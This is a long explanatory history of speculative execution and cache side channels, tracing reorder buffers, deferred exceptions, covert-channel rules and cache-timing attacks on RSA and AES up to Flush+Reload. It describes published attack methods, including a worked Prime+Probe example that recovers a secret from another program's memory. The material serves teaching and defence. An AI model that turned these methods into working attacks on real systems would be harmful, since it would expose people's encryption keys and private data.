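# Speculative execution and the twenty-year path to Spectre and Meltdown

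## Speculative execution and the promise to undo wrong guesses

In speculative execution, a processor runs instructions before it has determined whether the program needs them. The program finishes sooner if the processor guessed right; otherwise the processor discards the results and takes the other path. Nearly every fast processor designed since the mid-1990s works this way. In 2017 several groups of researchers independently found that the discarded work leaves traces from which a program can recover data it has no permission to read. They published two such attacks, Spectre and Meltdown, in January 2018. The kind of hardware they exploited had by then been on sale for more than twenty years.

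The attacks live in a gap between what processor makers undertake to deliver and how their chips deliver it, so the undertaking comes first.

### What a program can see

A processor runs a program as a long list of simple instructions, such as adding two numbers, copying a number from memory, comparing two values, or jumping to another place in the list. A jump that depends on the outcome of a comparison is called a conditional branch, and every "if" and every loop contains at least one. The processor keeps the numbers it is currently using in registers, a small set of named slots inside it (Intel's x86 instruction set has sixteen for general use). Another register, the program counter, holds the address of the current instruction. Everything else is in memory, on separate chips, and the program loads values from there as needed.

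Programs share the machine with each other and with the operating system, whose core, the kernel, runs in a privileged mode. Ordinary programs run in user mode and make system calls to the kernel when they need to open a file or send data over a network. To keep programs and the kernel apart, the processor translates every memory address through page tables. The kernel maintains these tables, which record the physical location of each block of memory, typically 4 kilobytes, and who may access it. In his lecture *Exploiting modern microarchitectures*, the Red Hat computer architect Jon Masters points out that Linux used to map all of the machine's physical memory into the address space of every running program, because this made system calls faster. The kernel's data therefore had addresses in every program's address space, and only the permission settings in the page tables prevented programs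 from reading it.

When a program tries to access such an address, the processor raises an exception, which stops the program and hands control to the kernel. The kernel normally terminates the program with an error. Exceptions also occur in normal operation. If the kernel has moved a block of memory to disk, the next access to it raises an exception called a page fault. The kernel then fetches the block, and the program resumes without any sign of the interruption.

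### A definition of correctness without time

On 7 April 1964 IBM announced the System/360, a family of six computers that could all run the same programs. Before then, a customer who outgrew a machine often had to rewrite the software for the next one. Amdahl, Blaauw and Brooks (1964) explained how IBM had avoided this in *Architecture of the IBM System/360*. They separated the machine as the programmer sees it from the machine as the engineer builds it, and used the word "architecture" only for the programmer's view. According to Oklobdzija's *Computer Organization*, this was the first definition of computer architecture. The engineer's side, the internal machinery that carries out the architecture at a particular speed and cost, is now called microarchitecture.

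Amdahl and his co-authors also defined "strictly program compatible", their term for the six models. A valid program that runs on one configuration will run on another with at least the same storage, devices and optional features, so long as its logic "will not depend implicitly upon time of execution". A program could depend on time explicitly, by testing a timer or checking whether an input operation had finished, but it could not assume that an addition would take a particular number of microseconds.

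IBM seems to have had little choice but to leave timing out of the instruction set's guarantees. The fastest model was about 50 times as fast as the slowest, and a guarantee about duration would have held the expensive machines to the pace of the cheap ones. Leaving timing out made the family of machines possible, and the rest of the industry continued to do so. *On the Spectre and Meltdown Processor Security Vulnerabilities* (Hill, Masters and colleagues, 2019) traces the accepted notion of correct hardware back to this point. Under that notion, a processor is correct if its behaviour, apart from timing, complies with the published instruction set.

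Amdahl and colleagues also considered security in 1964, listing "tamper-proof storage protection" and a protected supervisor program among their premises. But a definition of this form can express protection only in terms of which reads succeed and which fail. A chip can therefore satisfy it completely even if the time one program's instructions take varies with another program's data.

### The cache

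The most important part of the microarchitecture for this story is the cache, a small, fast memory on the processor chip that holds copies of recently used data. Programs tend to use the same data again soon, so a small cache can serve most accesses. *Spectre/Meltdown & What It Means for Future Design 1* (McLellan, 2018), a report on a panel at the Hot Chips conference, gives round figures of about 0.5 nanoseconds to read a value from the cache and about 100 nanoseconds to read it from main memory. The processor goes through some 200 clock cycles before a value arrives from main memory.

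Caches move data in lines, usually of 64 or 128 bytes, and are arranged in levels because larger memories are slower. Each core of Intel's Skylake design, for instance, has 32 kilobytes for data at the innermost level and 256 kilobytes at the next. A load returns the same value whether it comes from the cache or from main memory, and only the delay differs, so the cache's contents are not part of the architecture as the term was defined in 1964.

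The remaining cache misses cause long delays. A processor that can start four instructions per cycle could start 800 in the time a single trip to memory takes. Most of the techniques in the rest of this section are designed to use that time.

### Running instructions out of order

Instructions that follow a slow one often don't need its result. In 1967 the IBM engineer Robert Tomasulo, in *An Efficient Algorithm for Exploiting Multiple Arithmetic Units*, described hardware that could find such instructions and run them early. He had designed it for the floating-point section of the System/360 Model 91, which had an adder and a separate multiplier/divider that were difficult to keep in use at the same time without corrupting the program. An instruction must not use a register that an earlier instruction has yet to write to. The simplest way to enforce this is to give each register a "busy"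 bit and hold up any instruction that needs a busy register, but this also holds up every instruction behind it.

Tomasulo placed small waiting areas, which he named reservation stations, in front of the arithmetic units, three for the adder and two for the multiplier/divider. The decoder sends an instruction to a free station even if its inputs have not been computed yet. The station receives a tag in place of each missing input, a four-bit number that identifies the unit that will produce the value. When a unit finishes, it broadcasts its result and tag over the common data bus, a set of wires that reaches every station and register, and each station holding that tag copies the value. An instruction can start as soon as both of its inputs are in place and the unit is free, even if earlier instructions in the program are still waiting.

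His example is the sum A + B + C + D × E. The sequence takes 31 cycles with busy bits alone and 26 with reservation stations, because they let the addition of A and B run during the multiplication, ahead of another addition that comes earlier in the program.

The tags also made possible what architects call register renaming. Suppose a program loads two numbers into registers 1 and 2 and adds them, then reuses both registers for an unrelated sum. Because a tag refers to the producer of a value rather than to a named register, the hardware can keep both versions of register 1 and finish the second sum while the first still waits for memory. The Model 91 hardware looked about eight instructions ahead.

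### Taking results back

The Model 91 could not cancel a result once an instruction had produced it, which caused problems whenever something went wrong partway through. *Implementing Precise Interrupts in Pipelined Processors* (Smith and Pleszkun, 1988) illustrates this with a loop that adds two arrays element by element. The floating-point addition takes six clock periods. The integer addition that advances the loop counter comes next in the program but takes only two, so the counter changes first. If the floating-point addition then overflows, the kernel takes over a machine whose counter has already moved past an addition that never finished. Executing the program one step at a time could not have produced that state.

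An interrupt is precise when the saved state matches sequential execution. This means that every instruction before the saved program counter has finished correctly, no instruction after it has had any effect, and the faulting instruction has either completed or not begun. Without precise interrupts, a program generally cannot resume after a page fault, which makes virtual memory (the scheme that moves blocks of memory out to disk) very awkward to support. The IBM Model 91 gave imprecise interrupts for floating-point errors, which violated its own architecture, and most of IBM's later models went back to changing the state in strict program order. Control Data's 6600 and the Cray machines kept their speed but had some imprecise interrupts and no virtual memory.

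Smith and Pleszkun compared five remedies, of which the reorder buffer has stayed in use the longest. It is a circular list with a head and a tail. Each instruction takes the next entry at the tail when it issues, so the list preserves program order. Instructions may finish in any order, but each records its result and any exception it caused in its own entry. The hardware checks only the entry at the head, which belongs to the oldest instruction. If that instruction has finished without an exception, the hardware writes its result to the real register and advances the head. If the entry carries an exception, the hardware stops all further writes to the registers, discards the entries behind it and calls the kernel. Stores to memory wait until every earlier instruction is known to be free of exceptions. The step at which a result becomes official is now called retirement.

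To measure how much precise interrupts would slow a machine, the two researchers simulated a Cray-1S running fourteen standard numerical loops. Making instructions finish in program order slowed it by 16 percent. A reorder buffer of eight entries reduced the loss to 12 percent, and letting later instructions read results from the buffer before the instructions that produced them had retired reduced it to 3 percent. These figures are for the better of two ways of handling stores. A designer could therefore run instructions in almost any order and still make the machine appear strictly sequential from the outside, with little loss of speed.

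### From exceptions to guesses

Smith and Pleszkun set conditional branches aside as a separate problem. But a buffer that can cancel every instruction after a faulting one can also cancel every instruction after a branch that was guessed wrong, and the lecture notes for *CS425 Computer Systems Architecture* present recovery from a wrong guess and recovery from an exception as the same task. A processor with a reorder buffer can therefore guess which way a branch will go and continue, instead of waiting for the branch's condition to arrive from memory.

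The guesses are usually right. Even a crude rule, that each branch will do what it did last time, is right for most turns of most loops. According to Masters, newer chips reach accuracies above 99 percent on some workloads by combining a record of each branch's recent outcomes with the recent outcomes of branches in general, since one "if" often helps predict another. To save space and time, the predictor generally looks up a branch by only part of its address, so two unrelated branches can share a record and disturb each other's predictions. Designers knew about this interference and treated it as a small loss of speed.

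Processors need such accuracy because they make many guesses in a row. If one instruction in six is a branch, a rough figure for ordinary code, a processor working 224 instructions ahead has guessed about 37 branches. The chance that all 37 guesses are right is about 69 percent if each guess is 99 percent accurate, but only about 15 percent if each is 95 percent accurate.

Intel combined these pieces in the Pentium Pro of 1995, which it developed under the code name P6 and marketed with the phrase "Dynamic Execution". The previous Pentium could run two instructions at once, but only in program order. Microprocessor Report (1995), an industry newsletter, described the new design before its release. An in-order front end decodes x86 instructions into simpler internal operations and sends them to an out-of-order engine with a 20-entry reservation station. A 40-entry reorder buffer keeps track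 of their original sequence. Other makers introduced similar designs within a few years of Intel's, also descended from Tomasulo's scheme, in the PowerPC 604, the MIPS R10000, Hewlett-Packard's PA-8000 and, later in the decade, Digital's Alpha 21264.

The buffers grew because memory fell further behind processors. At 200 MHz, the top speed in Microprocessor Report's *Intel Boosts Pentium Pro to 200 MHz*, a clock cycle lasts 5 nanoseconds, so a 100-nanosecond wait takes 20 cycles. On the chips McLellan had in mind, the same wait takes 200. Kocher, Horn and colleagues (2019) note in *Spectre Attacks* that clock rates had mostly reached their ceiling with a 3.8 GHz Pentium 4 in 2004 and that memory delays were hardly improving, so designers had to work on the average case, using caches to shorten the waits and speculation to get work done during them.

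| Processor | Instructions or internal operations in view |
|---|---|
| IBM System/360 Model 91 (1967) | about 8 |
| Intel Pentium Pro (1995) | 40 |
| IBM POWER8 | 224 |
| Intel Skylake | 224 |

Skylake's buffer is more than five times the size of the Pentium Pro's, but it is still too small to keep the processor busy for a full memory access. Hill and colleagues give the chip's issue rate as four instructions per cycle. At that rate, the buffer's 224 entries fill in 56 cycles, and the processor is idle for the remaining 144 cycles of the access.

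McLellan reports that a processor without caches or speculation would run at under 5 percent of current performance. Most of that loss probably comes from removing the caches, because the 200 to 1 ratio between memory and cache would suggest a similar figure by itself. Hill and his co-authors conjecture only that removing speculation would make it hard to deliver a viable high-performance product. Neither source measures the contribution of speculation separately, but no one in this literature proposes selling a fast chip without it.

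### One wrong guess, cycle by cycle

The following fragment fetches the value at address y and adds one to it, but only if the value at address x is not zero.

1. Load the value at x into r1.
2. If r1 is zero, jump to instruction 5.
3. Load the value at y into r2.
4. Add 1 to r2 and put the sum in r3.
5. Continue with the rest of the program.

Suppose x holds 0, so the program should jump. On recent passes x was not zero, so the predictor's record for this branch is "no jump". No cache has a copy of x. The value at y is 30, and it is cached in an outer level, 40 cycles away. r1, r2 and r3 start at 9, 7 and 5. To keep the count simple, the processor in this example starts one instruction per cycle, and the delays are round numbers.

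| Cycle | What happens | Official r1, r2, r3 | In the innermost cache |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The load of x starts. Memory will answer in cycle 201. | 9, 7, 5 | neither x nor y |
| 2 | The branch needs r1, which is not there. The predictor supplies "no jump". | 9, 7, 5 | neither |
| 3 | The load of y starts, on the strength of the guess. | 9, 7, 5 | neither |
| 4 | The addition enters a reservation station and waits for r2. | 9, 7, 5 | neither |
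| 43 | The value 30 arrives and goes into the reorder buffer. The line containing y enters the innermost cache. | 9, 7, 5 | y |
| 44 | The addition runs, and its result, 31, goes into the buffer. | 9, 7, 5 | y |
| 45–200 | Later instructions run in the same way. None can retire, because the load of x is still at the head of the buffer. | 9, 7, 5 | y |
| 201 | The value of x arrives: 0. | 9, 7, 5 | x and y |
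| 202 | The load of x retires. The branch condition shows that the guess was wrong, and the processor discards every entry behind the branch. | 0, 7, 5 | x and y |
| 203 | The processor starts again at instruction 5, with r2 = 7 and r3 = 5. | 0, 7, 5 | x and y |

Instructions 3 and 4 are transient instructions, meaning that the processor executed them but never retired them. In this design, restoring the registers takes little more than deleting buffer entries, since the values 30 and 31 never left the buffer. Another scheme that Smith and Pleszkun compared, the history buffer, writes results into the registers at once and saves the old contents, which the hardware copies back after an error, so a program gets the same results under either scheme.

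If x had not been zero, the addition would have been ready long before cycle 201, along with much of what follows it. A processor that waited at the branch would not have started fetching y until x arrived, and would have finished the sum about 40 cycles later. A wrong guess wastes only some energy and the few cycles needed to refill the pipeline, since the processor would have spent the 200 cycles waiting anyway.

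### What the processor does not restore

After cycle 203 the registers, the program counter and the contents of memory are exactly what a sequential machine would have produced, but the last column of the table differs. A sequential machine would never have loaded y, so y would still be in the outer cache. The predictor has also recorded the outcome of this branch, and on some designs branches on the discarded path may have altered its records too. Address translations looked up for discarded loads can also stay in the small buffer where the processor keeps recent translations. A program could detect the change in the cache by timing a read of y, and Spectre and Meltdown exploit this.

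Every component that Spectre exploits met its specification. Kocher and colleagues ask whether Spectre is a bug at all, since the predictor learned from history as intended, the processor correctly restored the architectural state after wrong guesses, and caches are allowed to hold state.

Designers also knew that a cache can get ahead of the program. Smith and Pleszkun discuss this problem for stores in 1988. For speed, a store should write to the cache before the hardware knows that all earlier instructions are free of exceptions, so the cache contents may "run ahead" of the precise state. If an interrupt arrives at that moment, the cache holds a value that the program has not yet written in the precise state. They suggest either emptying the cache, which they expect to hurt performance, or logging the old contents and restoring them, as for registers. They therefore had a method for undoing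 changes to a cache thirty years before Spectre, but they wanted it to prevent wrong values. They do not discuss cache lines brought in by cancelled loads. By their standard they had no reason to, because such a line is an accurate copy of memory and will not cause a later instruction to compute a wrong result.

Leaving the loaded data in the cache could even help performance. A program often needs the data it touches on one side of a branch soon afterwards anyway, so a discarded load can act as a useful early fetch. Architects later proposed runahead execution, which relies on this effect. While the processor waits for memory, it continues through the program, discards every result, and keeps only the cache lines it has fetched.

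### Exceptions that wait for retirement

The designer must also decide how to handle speculative loads from forbidden addresses. Programs routinely check that an address is valid before they use it. If the predictor wrongly guesses that the check will pass, the processor will try to load from a bad address before it discovers the mistake. Raising an exception immediately would crash a correct program, so at first the processor only marks the load's entry in the reorder buffer. If the load reaches the head of the buffer, it was on the path the program actually took, and the processor raises the exception for the kernel to handle. If the branch went the other way, the processor discards the entry and its mark. Any design that speculates past branches and keeps exceptions precise has to defer exceptions in a similar way.

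During this deferral, a cautious design withholds the forbidden value from the instructions that depend on it, but some designs pass it on. Masters explains that the permission mark is in the page-table entry, which the processor needs a moment to look up. A common optimisation uses that moment to start searching the innermost cache, using the part of the address that translation leaves unchanged. Some chips likewise check the permission in parallel with the load. Nearly all loads are permitted, and making each one wait for its check could slow them all down. The argument for not waiting was that a speculative load has no official effect, because the processor will cancel the load and everything that used its value if the check fails.

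That reasoning is sound under the 1964 definition. The forbidden value never reaches an official register, and the exception arrives exactly where sequential order puts it. But before the exception arrives, transient instructions can briefly compute with the kernel's data, which made Meltdown possible.

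## Covert channels, side channels and the cache

A cache line left behind by a cancelled load helps an attacker only if the attacker can detect it. Engineers who built computers for classified work had described methods for doing this by 1990, before the Pentium Pro, and cryptographers developed them largely separately between 1996 and 2005. By 2014 an ordinary program could detect whether another program had just used a particular 64-byte line of memory.

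### Leaks with and without a willing sender

A covert channel is a means by which one program deliberately passes information to another over a path not meant for communication. Suppose a program is allowed to read secret files but not to send anything out. It can still keep the processor busy for a tenth of a second to signal a 1 and stay idle to signal a 0, while a second program measures how fast its own work runs. A side channel uses the same kind of path, but the sender is a victim program that leaks information unintentionally. The sender on a covert channel can repeat the message, add error-correcting codes and pick the resource with the clearest signal. The receiver on a side channel is limited to the traces the victim's code leaves, though it can often choose when the victim runs and on what input.

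*Hints for Computer System Design* (Lampson, 1983) describes an attack on passwords in TENEX, a 1970s operating system, that is a good test of the distinction. To get access to another directory, a program made a system call, CONNECT, and supplied the password. The kernel compared this with the correct password character by character and stopped at the first mismatch. After a wrong password, it waited three seconds to slow down guessing. TENEX also notified a program of any reference to a nonexistent page of memory, even if the kernel had made the reference on the program's behalf.

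The attacker therefore placed a guess in memory so that its first character was the last byte of one page and the next page did not exist. If the character was wrong, the kernel stopped there and reported a bad password. If it was right, the kernel tried to read the second character from the missing page, and the attacker's program received the notification. The attacker then moved the guess back by one byte and found the second character in the same way. TENEX characters had 128 possible values, so each took about 64 tries on average. An eight-character password took about 512 tries, or some 25 minutes with the delays. Guessing whole passwords would have taken 2⁵⁵ tries on average, or more than three billion years at three seconds each.

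Covert and side channels differ only in whether the sender cooperates. The sender here is the kernel's password check, which leaks by accident, so this is a side channel. In Lampson's version the attacker needs no clock, because the operating system sends the signal as a notification, though people often retell it as a timing attack.

Lampson attributes the flaw to the complexity of the interface. Each feature looked harmless, and the designers did not notice what the features allowed together. The attack was fast because it confirmed the secret in small pieces, as most later attacks on encryption keys do.

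### Confining programs in military systems

Ten years earlier Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, had asked how a customer could run someone else's program on confidential data and be sure it would not pass the data to the program's owner. The program might copy the data into a file or encode it in the bill. It might also vary how often it fetched pages from disk, so that another program could read the message from changes in the machine's performance. Even a slight effect on performance is enough, because a suitable code can get a message through any amount of noise, though slowly. Lampson called paths like the effect on performance "covert channels", "not intended for information transfer at all".

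He proposed letting the customer specify everything the program could put into such a channel. The operating system would enforce the specification, if necessary by slowing the program down or adding spurious disk accesses. If that took too many resources, the customer could settle for a limit on the channel's capacity. Lampson doubted that anyone would find a rigorous way to identify every channel in a system of even moderate complexity.

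Around 1976 Tom Van Vleck, who worked on the Multics operating system, told his colleague Bob Mullen that timing channels were too slow and noisy to matter. A few days later, Van Vleck recalls on the Multicians site, Mullen showed him two programs on a busy machine at MIT. The second program printed a phrase a few seconds after it was typed into the first, with an occasional wrong letter. The first program sent the phrase by reading certain pages of a public library file and leaving others alone. The second then read every page and timed it, since a page already in memory arrived much sooner than one on disk. Van Vleck concluded that any resource programs share dynamically is a channel.

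The US Department of Defense included rules for covert channels in its *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria* of 1983, known as the Orange Book. The book graded systems from D up to A1, and manufacturers seeking B2 or higher had to look for covert channels and estimate their capacity. Its chapter *A Guideline on Covert Channels* classes bandwidth above 100 bits per second as "high", because many computer terminals ran at about that rate. It describes channels below 1 bit per second as acceptable for most uses, and recommends that systems be able to log the use of any channel faster than 1 bit every ten seconds.

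These limits make more sense for documents than for keys. At 1 bit per second, a 2,000-character page of text takes more than four hours to leak, but a 128-bit encryption key takes about two minutes.

The rules also applied only to systems with mandatory access control, in which the system itself enforces clearances such as Secret and Top Secret and users cannot override them. Gligor (1993) explains why in *A Guide to Understanding Covert Channel Analysis of Trusted Systems*. On an ordinary system, users decide who may read their files, so a malicious program running on a user's behalf can copy the files to someone else by legitimate means. A covert channel adds nothing to what the program can already do. This argument is sound for a malicious sender, but it does not cover side channels. A non-malicious encryption program would never copy its key into a shared file, so a leak through the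 machine's timing gives an attacker information they could not otherwise get.

### The cache in the VAX security kernel

Digital Equipment Corporation sought the top grade, A1, for a security kernel for its VAX computers, and its engineers found that covert channels in the hardware were the hardest to close. Hu and Mason's *Lattice scheduler method for reducing the impact of covert-channel countermeasures*, a patent application that Digital filed in 1990, describes a channel through the processor's cache. A receiving program reads some data, which puts copies in the cache. When the sending program runs, it overwrites selected parts of the cache to send a 1, or leaves them intact to send a 0. The receiver then reads its data again and times how long this takes.

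An operating system can close this channel by clearing the cache whenever it switches from one program to another, but according to the application, this would significantly reduce performance. The lattice scheduler clears the cache less often. A program with Top Secret clearance may read Secret data openly, so a hidden channel from Secret to Top Secret gives it no information it couldn't already get. If the scheduler runs Unclassified, Secret and Top Secret programs in that order, it has to clear the cache only once per round, when it returns to Unclassified. The order is only partial, because programs may also carry categories such as NATO or NUCLEAR. Two programs with different categories may not read each other's data, so the scheduler must still clear the cache when it switches between them.

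Another countermeasure, which Hu (1992) called fuzzy time, was a set of techniques that add noise to every clock available to a program, including the receiver's. Hu was most concerned about a channel that ran over the bus, the set of wires that connects several processors to a shared memory. The sender signals a 1 by flooding the bus with requests for a millisecond, and the receiver detects it by timing its own requests, which slow down. Gray, in *On Introducing Noise into the Bus-Contention Channel*, puts the capacity at more than 1,000 bits per second, ten times the Orange Book's threshold for "high".

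Under fuzzy time, the VAX kernel held back interrupts, incoming data and everything else that could serve as a clock, and delivered them at random intervals averaging 20 milliseconds. The receiver could then take only about 50 readings per second instead of 1,000, and the sender could not tell when a reading began. Hu reported that fuzzy time reduced the channel to less than 10 bits per second and used 5 to 6 percent of processor time.

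Gray was not satisfied with that figure because it was only a lower limit. Digital's team had written a sender and a receiver and measured how fast they communicated, and a cleverer attacker might do better. An upper limit would have required the channel's capacity in the mathematical sense, but calculating this for even a tenth of a second meant searching over probabilities for 2¹⁰⁰ possible input sequences. Gray proposed a bus that switches at random between a secure and an insecure mode and has a capacity one can calculate. *Architectural Implications of Covert Channels* (Proctor and Neumann, 1992) suggested more fundamental changes to computers that hold data at several levels of secrecy.

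Work on cache channels slowed when Digital cancelled the VAX security kernel. By then, Digital's engineers had described the sender, the receiver, the timed reads and the drawbacks of a fix. They had assumed a malicious sender, whereas the cryptographers who studied the cache next started with code that was not meant to leak information.

### Timing attacks on encryption keys

In 1996 Paul Kocher, later first author of *Spectre Attacks*, published *Timing Attacks on Implementations of Diffie-Hellman, RSA, DSS, and Other Systems*. RSA, a widely used public-key scheme, signs or decrypts a message by raising a number *a* to a secret power *d* and keeping the remainder after division by a large number. The usual method goes through the binary digits of *d* from the left. At each digit it squares the running result, and if the digit is 1 it also multiplies by *a*. For *d* = 13, which is 1101 in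 binary, the program starts with *a* for the first digit, then computes *a*² and *a*³ for the second, *a*⁶ for the third, and *a*¹² and *a*¹³ for the last. The sequence of operations, and therefore the running time, depends on the key.

Kocher's attacker knows the inputs and total running times of many such calculations. Having worked out the first digits of the key, the attacker can compute how long the corresponding steps should have taken for each input and subtract this from the total. A correct guess at the next digit removes a real source of variation, so the remaining times vary less, while a wrong guess subtracts an unrelated quantity and makes them vary more. For example, if each step's time varies independently with variance V, a 512-digit key with 100 known digits leaves a variance of 412V, plus measurement error. A correct guess at the next digit lowers this to 411V, and a wrong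 one raises it to 413V. With enough measurements, the attacker can tell these apart and confirm the key digit by digit.

One defence Kocher proposed was blinding, in which the program multiplies the message by a random number before the calculation and removes the effect afterwards. The attacker then doesn't know the input to the calculation, so cannot predict how long it will take. OpenSSL, the most widely used encryption library, turned blinding on by default in 2003, after David Brumley and Dan Boneh extracted an RSA key from a server over a local network.

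Kocher listed cache hits among the reasons why running times vary. Ciphers such as DES and its successor AES, which encrypt short blocks of data with a shared secret key, are an obvious target because fast software versions look up values in tables at positions that depend on the key. In 2002 Dan Page of the University of Bristol devised an attack on DES for a simulated cache that needed about a thousand chosen messages and around 2³² steps of computation. In 2003 Yukiyasu Tsunoo and colleagues attacked DES on a real machine, a 600 MHz Pentium III. They used the time saved when two lookups in one encryption fall on the same cache line, and recovered the key from about eight million known messages with a success rate above 90 percent.

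The US standards institute NIST had meanwhile chosen AES in an open competition. Its final report in 2000 classed table lookups as safe from timing attacks.

### Reading one value from the cache

The table attacks depend on exclusive-or, or XOR, which compares two numbers bit by bit and gives a 1 where they differ. Applying the same number twice cancels out, so anyone who knows *p* and *p* XOR *k* can calculate *k*. In its first round, AES looks up each table at a position that is one byte of the message XOR one byte of the key. An attacker who knows the message and discovers which position the program read can therefore calculate the key byte.

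A smaller example shows how an attacker can find the position. A victim program has a table of eight entries, each on its own cache line, and a secret *k* between 0 and 7. Given a message *p*, the program reads entry *p* XOR *k*. The attacker's program cannot read the table or *k*, but it knows *p* and runs on the same processor. The innermost cache has 32 sets with room for four lines each, and a line's address determines its set. Entry 0 of the table belongs in set 0, entry 1 in set 1, and so on.

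1. The attacker reads four lines of its own data for each of the eight sets, which fills them.
2. The victim runs once. The entry it reads pushes out some of the attacker's data in one set.
3. The attacker reads its own lines again, one set at a time, and times each set.

This example uses the sizes and approximate times for the Pentium 4 in Percival's *Cache Missing for Fun and Profit*. Reading all four lines of a set takes about 120 cycles if they are still in the cache and more than 170 if some have to be fetched from the next cache.

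| Set | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cycles after a run with p = 0 | 121 | 119 | 178 | 122 | 120 | 181 | 120 | 123 |
| Cycles after a run with p = 3 | 120 | 122 | 176 | 121 | 119 | 120 | 183 | 121 |

Two sets are slow after each run, because the victim also uses some other data. After the first run, *k* could be 2 or 5. After the second, it could be 2 XOR 3, which is 1, or 6 XOR 3, which is 5. Only 5 fits both runs, so *k* is 5. The attacker has learned a number from another program's private memory using only a clock and permitted reads of its own data.

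In real AES tables, sixteen four-byte entries share each 64-byte cache line, so the attacker learns which line the victim used but not which entry on it. This reveals the upper four bits of each key byte, or 64 bits of a 128-bit key.

### Three attacks in 2005

Daniel Bernstein of the University of Illinois at Chicago published *Cache-timing attacks on AES* in April 2005. He attacked a Pentium III server that encrypted incoming packets with OpenSSL's AES. He used only the total time of each encryption and didn't need to run a program on the server.

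Bernstein first sent packets to a server identical to the target, whose key he knew, and recorded the average time for every possible value of each message byte. Some table positions were consistently slower because other activity on the server tended to push them out of the cache. He then took the same measurements on the target. If position 20 is slow on the reference machine, and message byte 85 is slow on the target, the key byte is probably 20 XOR 85, which is 65. The attack took close to 200 million timed encryptions. The timings identified 105 of the 128 key bits, and he found the rest by trying the remaining 2²³ keys, as he explained in a later message, *AES cache timing attack* (Bernstein, 2005).

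A month later Colin Percival, a developer of the FreeBSD operating system, described a spy program for the 2.8 GHz Pentium 4 with Hyper-Threading, which runs two programs at the same time on one processor core, where they share the innermost cache. Percival first built a covert channel. The sender had one memory address for each of the cache's 32 sets, and read that address to send a 1 in the corresponding position. The spy measured all 32 sets, as in the worked example. The channel could carry 32 bits in about 5,000 cycles, with an error rate of just under 25 percent.

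This amounts to about 18 million raw bits per second. At an error rate of 25 percent, an ideal code could deliver about 0.19 bits of message for each bit sent, or about 420 kilobytes per second, close to Percival's figure of 400. The channel was therefore more than 30,000 times as fast as the Orange Book's threshold for "high". A similar channel through the larger outer cache carried about 100 kilobytes per second. Percival expected the outer-cache channel to work at a few kilobits per second even without Hyper-Threading, because that cache often keeps some of its contents when the system switches between programs.

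He then used the same spy process on OpenSSL while it made an RSA signature with a 1024-bit key. OpenSSL split the signature into two calculations with 512-bit exponents. To save time, it handled several bits of the exponent with a single multiplication, using a small table of precomputed odd powers of *a*. Squaring and multiplying used different working memory, so they left different footprints in the cache, and the spy process could record their order. Each multiplication revealed a 1, and a long run of squarings revealed some 0s, which gave about 200 of the 512 bits in each exponent.

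The multiplications also fetched a precomputed power from the table. In about half of them the spy could narrow the power to two candidates, which gave it another 110 bits on average. With 310 of 512 bits known, the rest of the key is easy to compute. Blinding does not stop this attack, because the spy does not need to know the input.

Later in the year Osvik, Shamir and Tromer (2005), in *Cache attacks and Countermeasures*, applied the method of the worked example to AES and named it Prime+Probe. Their most striking target was dm-crypt, the part of Linux that encrypts whole disk partitions. An attacker who can write a file on an encrypted partition, but has no access to the key, can make the kernel encrypt chosen data. The attacker fills the cache before each write and afterwards times how long it takes to read the same cached data again. The first round of AES gave the upper half of each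 key byte, and the second round, whose table positions depend on several key bytes at once, gave the rest. They recovered the full key after 800 writes, which took 65 milliseconds, and a few seconds of calculation.

In this attack an unprivileged program obtained a secret from the kernel even though the page tables worked correctly. According to the abstract, memory protection, sandboxing and virtualization do not prevent such attacks. The attack could recover a secret only if the kernel's own code used it as an index into a table, so it could not obtain a password or document that was just stored in kernel memory.

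### How programmers and vendors responded

Specialists disagreed about how serious the results were. In the thread *AES cache timing attack* (2005), Hal Finney, a cryptographic programmer, called Bernstein's attack "pretty alarming". He noted that the AES selection process had marked down other ciphers for uneven running times, but nobody had expected cache misses to matter much. The developer Tom St Denis (2005) considered the attack impractical because it needed a large amount of chosen plaintext. Peter Gutmann, another security researcher, pointed out that Bernstein had written the server himself and that it would encrypt whatever he sent. Finney replied in the same thread that the messages were random and that the server did not seem to return their encryptions.

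Some of the criticism was fair. The server included its own precise timings in its replies, and Finney accepted that an ordinary server would need more requests to average out the noise. The number needed soon fell, though. In *Cache-Collision Timing Attacks Against AES*, Joseph Bonneau and Ilya Mironov (2006) recovered a full key from about 8,000 timings under optimal conditions.

Werner Koch, the main developer of the encryption program GnuPG, advised against using private keys on a multi-user machine at all. Responding to a question about local attacks, Koch (2005), in *AES sidechannel attack by Osvik/Shamir/Tromer*, said that the machine's administrator could read the keys anyway. This was reasonable advice for a shared university computer, but it became harder to follow once companies began to rent virtual machines on hardware they shared with strangers.

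Percival had asked processor designers to limit how far one thread could push another's data out of the cache, and to avoid unrestricted cache sharing between the cores of future multi-core chips. He recommended that operating systems not run programs with different privileges on the same core at the same time, and that cryptographic libraries use code whose sequence of instructions and memory addresses does not depend on the key. He admitted that this last change would be a dramatic break with existing practice, as OpenSSL's large-number arithmetic alone contained over a thousand "if" statements, but he estimated that it could slow RSA by as little as 10 percent. He also considered taking away the clock, as Hu had done, but this fails on a machine with several processors, because a second thread can serve as a clock by incrementing a counter in memory.

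FreeBSD disabled Hyper-Threading by default in May 2005, but library authors made the most lasting changes. That year OpenSSL adopted an RSA routine contributed by Matthew Wood, an Intel engineer. It performs the same sequence of squarings and multiplications for every key and spreads the precomputed powers across memory so that fetching any of them touches the same cache lines. AES took longer to fix because avoiding lookup tables made the software slower. Emilia Käsper and Peter Schwabe published a fast version without table lookups in 2009, and in 2010 Intel began selling processors with AES instructions that need no tables in memory.

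Programmers call such code constant-time. No branch or memory address in it may depend on a secret, and a programmer can check this by following the program as written. The check covers the instructions that the program is supposed to execute. Each piece of code also has to be checked separately, so in practice the method protected keys in well-maintained libraries and little else.

The caches did not change. *AES cache timing attack* (Bellovin, 2005) mentions in a summary that Bernstein had also made suggestions to processor designers. But the multi-core chips Intel sold in the following years shared an outer cache among their cores without the separation Percival had asked for. Meanwhile, researchers extended the timing methods to branch predictors and the layout of kernel addresses.

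### Flush+Reload

In Prime+Probe, the attacker sees only that something entered a cache set. Many addresses belong to the same set, so the worked example needed a second run. In 2011, David Gullasch, Endre Bangerter and Stephan Krenn avoided this ambiguity in an attack on AES by watching memory that the attacker and victim shared. Yuval Yarom and Katrina Falkner of the University of Adelaide generalized the technique in *Flush+Reload* (2014) and made it work between different cores.

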